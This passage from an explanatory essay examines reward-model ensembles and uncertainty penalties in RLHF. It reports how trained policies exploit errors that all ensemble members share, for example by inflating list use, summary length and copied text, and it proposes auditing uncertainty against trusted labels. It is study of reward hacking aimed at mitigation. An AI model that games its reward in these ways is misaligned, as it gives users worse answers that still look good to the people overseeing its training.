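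The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. On the Reddit task, the largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 summaries, they gave the top score to different ones more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement. An ensemble can therefore detect differences that an accuracy test would miss.

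Averaging the scores of five reward models improved best-of-N selection. With the largest reward models on the Reddit task, the selected summaries beat the starting policy's 90% of the time when the five models came from different pretraining runs, 87.3% when they shared a pretraining run, and 85.3% with a single reward model. The differences between aggregation rules were small, and the plain average was usually at or near the top. In this study, most of the gain came from combining several models and little from penalising their disagreement.

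These win rates come from a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. PaLM 2, a separate language model, also favoured the ensembles but found more cases where further reinforcement learning made the responses worse. A judge trained on the same preferences can apparently miss some of the errors that a policy exploits.

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that training had exaggerated despite the ensemble. They found five:

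- In conversations, about 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists. After training, about half were.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- The longest passage that these summaries copied from the post also doubled.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became much shorter.
- The same summaries contained far fewer numbers, which makes a factual error less likely but also makes the summary less informative.

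They argue that the ensemble failed because all its members rewarded these habits. Ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples, but they tend to underestimate it for responses far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

The evidence that all five members agree is weaker for lists than for the other habits. The proportion of lists rose to about half for policies trained on three of the members, which suggests that the other two rewarded lists less. These tests also used the average score, so a rule based on the worst member might have produced fewer lists. That rule would have had less disagreement to use on factual summaries, where training on any of the members led to shorter text with fewer numbers.

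Consistent labelling errors can reduce measured uncertainty. In an experiment with PURM, Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the training labels. PURM's uncertainty rose until half of the labels were reversed, then fell as it predicted the reversed preference with increasing confidence. Sun and colleagues consider this correct behaviour because the labels had become more consistent. But if nearly all raters make the same mistake, the model will predict the mistaken preference with high confidence.

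### How far more variety helps

Ensembles built from different pretraining runs did better (90% versus 87.3%) and showed the least overoptimization in reinforcement learning, which supports the explanation that ensemble members were too similar. But these ensembles still produced the exaggerated habits and had hardly any advantage on factual summaries.

A simple model shows the limit. Suppose each member's error has a variance of 1 and any two members' errors have a correlation of ρ. For K members, the error of the average has a variance of

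ρ + (1 − ρ)/K,

while the expected variance of the scores within the ensemble is only 1 − ρ. With five members and ρ = 0.5, the average has an error variance of 0.6 and the measured disagreement is 0.5. With ρ = 0.9, the error variance rises to 0.92 and the measured disagreement falls to 0.1. The variance penalty is therefore smallest when the average is least reliable. Adding members can reduce the error variance only to ρ, so an ensemble has to lower ρ itself to do better.

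Training ensemble members on separate data is one way to make their errors less correlated. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) divides the comparisons into separate parts, trains a policy on each, and favours responses on which the policies agree. The paper proves that this method can compete with any policy that the data cover well, assuming that there are finitely many prompts and responses and that the labels come from a Bradley-Terry model of the true reward. Under the second assumption, the members' errors come only from chance, so separate samples make them independent. But if raters generally prefer flattery, every part of the data contains that preference, and splitting the data does not make the resulting errors independent.

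Different model families should help with the pretraining biases that Christian and colleagues found, and different groups of raters should help with biases in the labels. Only a standard outside the ensemble can reveal an error that all the families and raters share.

### Checking uncertainty against actual error

Trusted labels provide such a standard. They allow an auditor to test whether estimated uncertainty predicts actual error:

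1. Sample several responses per prompt from the current policy, and record μ and σ for each.
2. Collect trusted labels, convert them to the same scale, and subtract each prompt's average from both scores and labels.
3. Group the responses by σ and compute the average squared error in each group. If σ is informative, the error should rise with it. If σ also has the right size, the average squared error should roughly equal σ² after allowing for noise in the labels.
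4. Regress the signed error, μ − R, on σ².

The slope in the last step estimates the penalty weight that would remove any overrating associated with uncertainty. If responses with σ = 1 are overrated by 0.3 points relative to responses with σ near zero, the weight should be 0.3. With β = 0.5, the unifying formula would set the weight to 1 and underrate the σ = 1 responses by 0.7 points. If the slope is zero, uncertainty does not predict overrating, and the penalty is not justified as a correction for bias. Responses like C would appear in the third step as large errors in the group with the smallest σ.

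*RewardUQ* comes closest to this check. It trained four kinds of uncertainty-aware reward model on three preference datasets and tested them on RewardBench. Each model gave every response a range of plausible scores. A prediction counted as confident if the ranges for the two responses did not overlap, and the study measured how often confident predictions were wrong. No method was consistently best. The size of the underlying model and whether it had already been trained as a reward model affected the results most.

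The study also tested whether the ranges were consistent with observed preferences, and found an average error below 0.01. This test counts only lower bounds that are too high and upper bounds that are too low, so a model that always gave a range from 0 to 100% would have no error. The researchers had also used a limit of 0.01 on this error when they chose settings on validation data. The study used preference labels as the standard throughout, so it could not detect errors that the labels shared. It did not train any policies with the penalties.

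In the PURM study, PURM's uncertainty was higher on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than on ordinary English chat, while an ensemble's uncertainty was about the same on all of them. This shows that PURM can detect unfamiliar text, but the comparison did not measure whether its rewards were less accurate on that text.

### Conditions that hold in finance and not here

A correction for financial risk works because markets have several features that human judgement mostly lacks. The following comparison is an inference from the two fields, except for points with a named source.

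A financial contract eventually pays out, and researchers can compare the payoff with the price. Sun and colleagues note that most real-world alignment tasks have no explicit ground truth. Without one, developers cannot tell whether a penalised response was worse than its score suggested, and they may mistake the suppression of good but unusual answers for successful caution. In mathematics and programming, they can check the penalty against verified outcomes. Elsewhere, they can use a small sample of trusted labels, as long as the judges are not making the same mistakes as the reward model.

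Investors can also infer a price of risk from markets, because many assets with different exposures trade at the same time. Nothing comparable determines λ. Coste and colleagues used 0.5 for best-of-N and found that a range of values worked well. Sun and colleagues, who measured uncertainty differently, found that a weight of zero gave about the same result as the standard reward model, 10 worked best, and 50 prevented the policy from learning a stable strategy. Hahami and colleagues set λ to 1/(2β), but developers must still choose β.

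This leaves a version of the joint hypothesis problem. If a penalised policy performs badly, either the uncertainty estimates or the penalty weight may be wrong, and there are no other prices to help separate the two. The regression of error on σ² is a partial substitute, because it measures how much overrating accompanies uncertainty. It cannot determine how much average quality a developer should give up to avoid rare bad answers. That depends on the product, and the right choice for a medical assistant may differ from the right choice for a tool that writes jokes.

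Traders can profit by correcting a wrong price. In training, overrated responses earn the policy more reward, and their scores do not fall as it produces more of them. Developers therefore have to create an incentive to find errors. Automated searches, such as those of Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy and of *RewardExplainer*, can find some of these errors, and a company could also pay auditors for each confirmed error. But the errors must still be corrected, and a correction can shift the bias to another feature.

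Investors can add up gains and losses because both are in dollars, but rewards have no such common unit. Doubling all scores doubles the mean μ but quadruples the variance σ², so a variance penalty weight that suits one reward model may be far too strong for another. The weight 1/(2β) adjusts correctly if β doubles along with the scores.

Even scores on a common scale do not measure how much responses are worth. In Liu and colleagues' model of raters, the same difference in reward produces larger log-odds for a more reliable rater, so the unit depends partly on who did the rating. A good investment can offset a bad one, but it is much less clear that two slightly better poems make up for one dangerous answer about medicine. Developers can set separate limits for serious harms instead of adding everything into one score, although they then have to choose the limits.

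The last difference is probably the most damaging. Training a policy changes which responses the reward model has to judge, whereas selling insurance against a recession does not normally make a recession more likely. With an uncertainty penalty, the policy moves towards responses that have high scores and low disagreement. These include good responses, but also responses like C, which become more common as training continues. Training that relies on an uncertainty estimate can therefore make it inaccurate, even if it was accurate for the reference policy.

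A KL penalty slows this process. Eisenstein and colleagues call for uncertainty estimates that account for a response's distance from the preference data. Such estimates would treat an answer made entirely of lists as uncertain even if every reward model scored it highly. They would also penalise good new answers, so they are most useful for deciding where to collect labels. Developers can then retrain the reward models on responses from the current policy. Coste and colleagues kept their reward models fixed throughout training and left open whether ensembles bring similar gains when developers keep updating the reward models with new human feedback.
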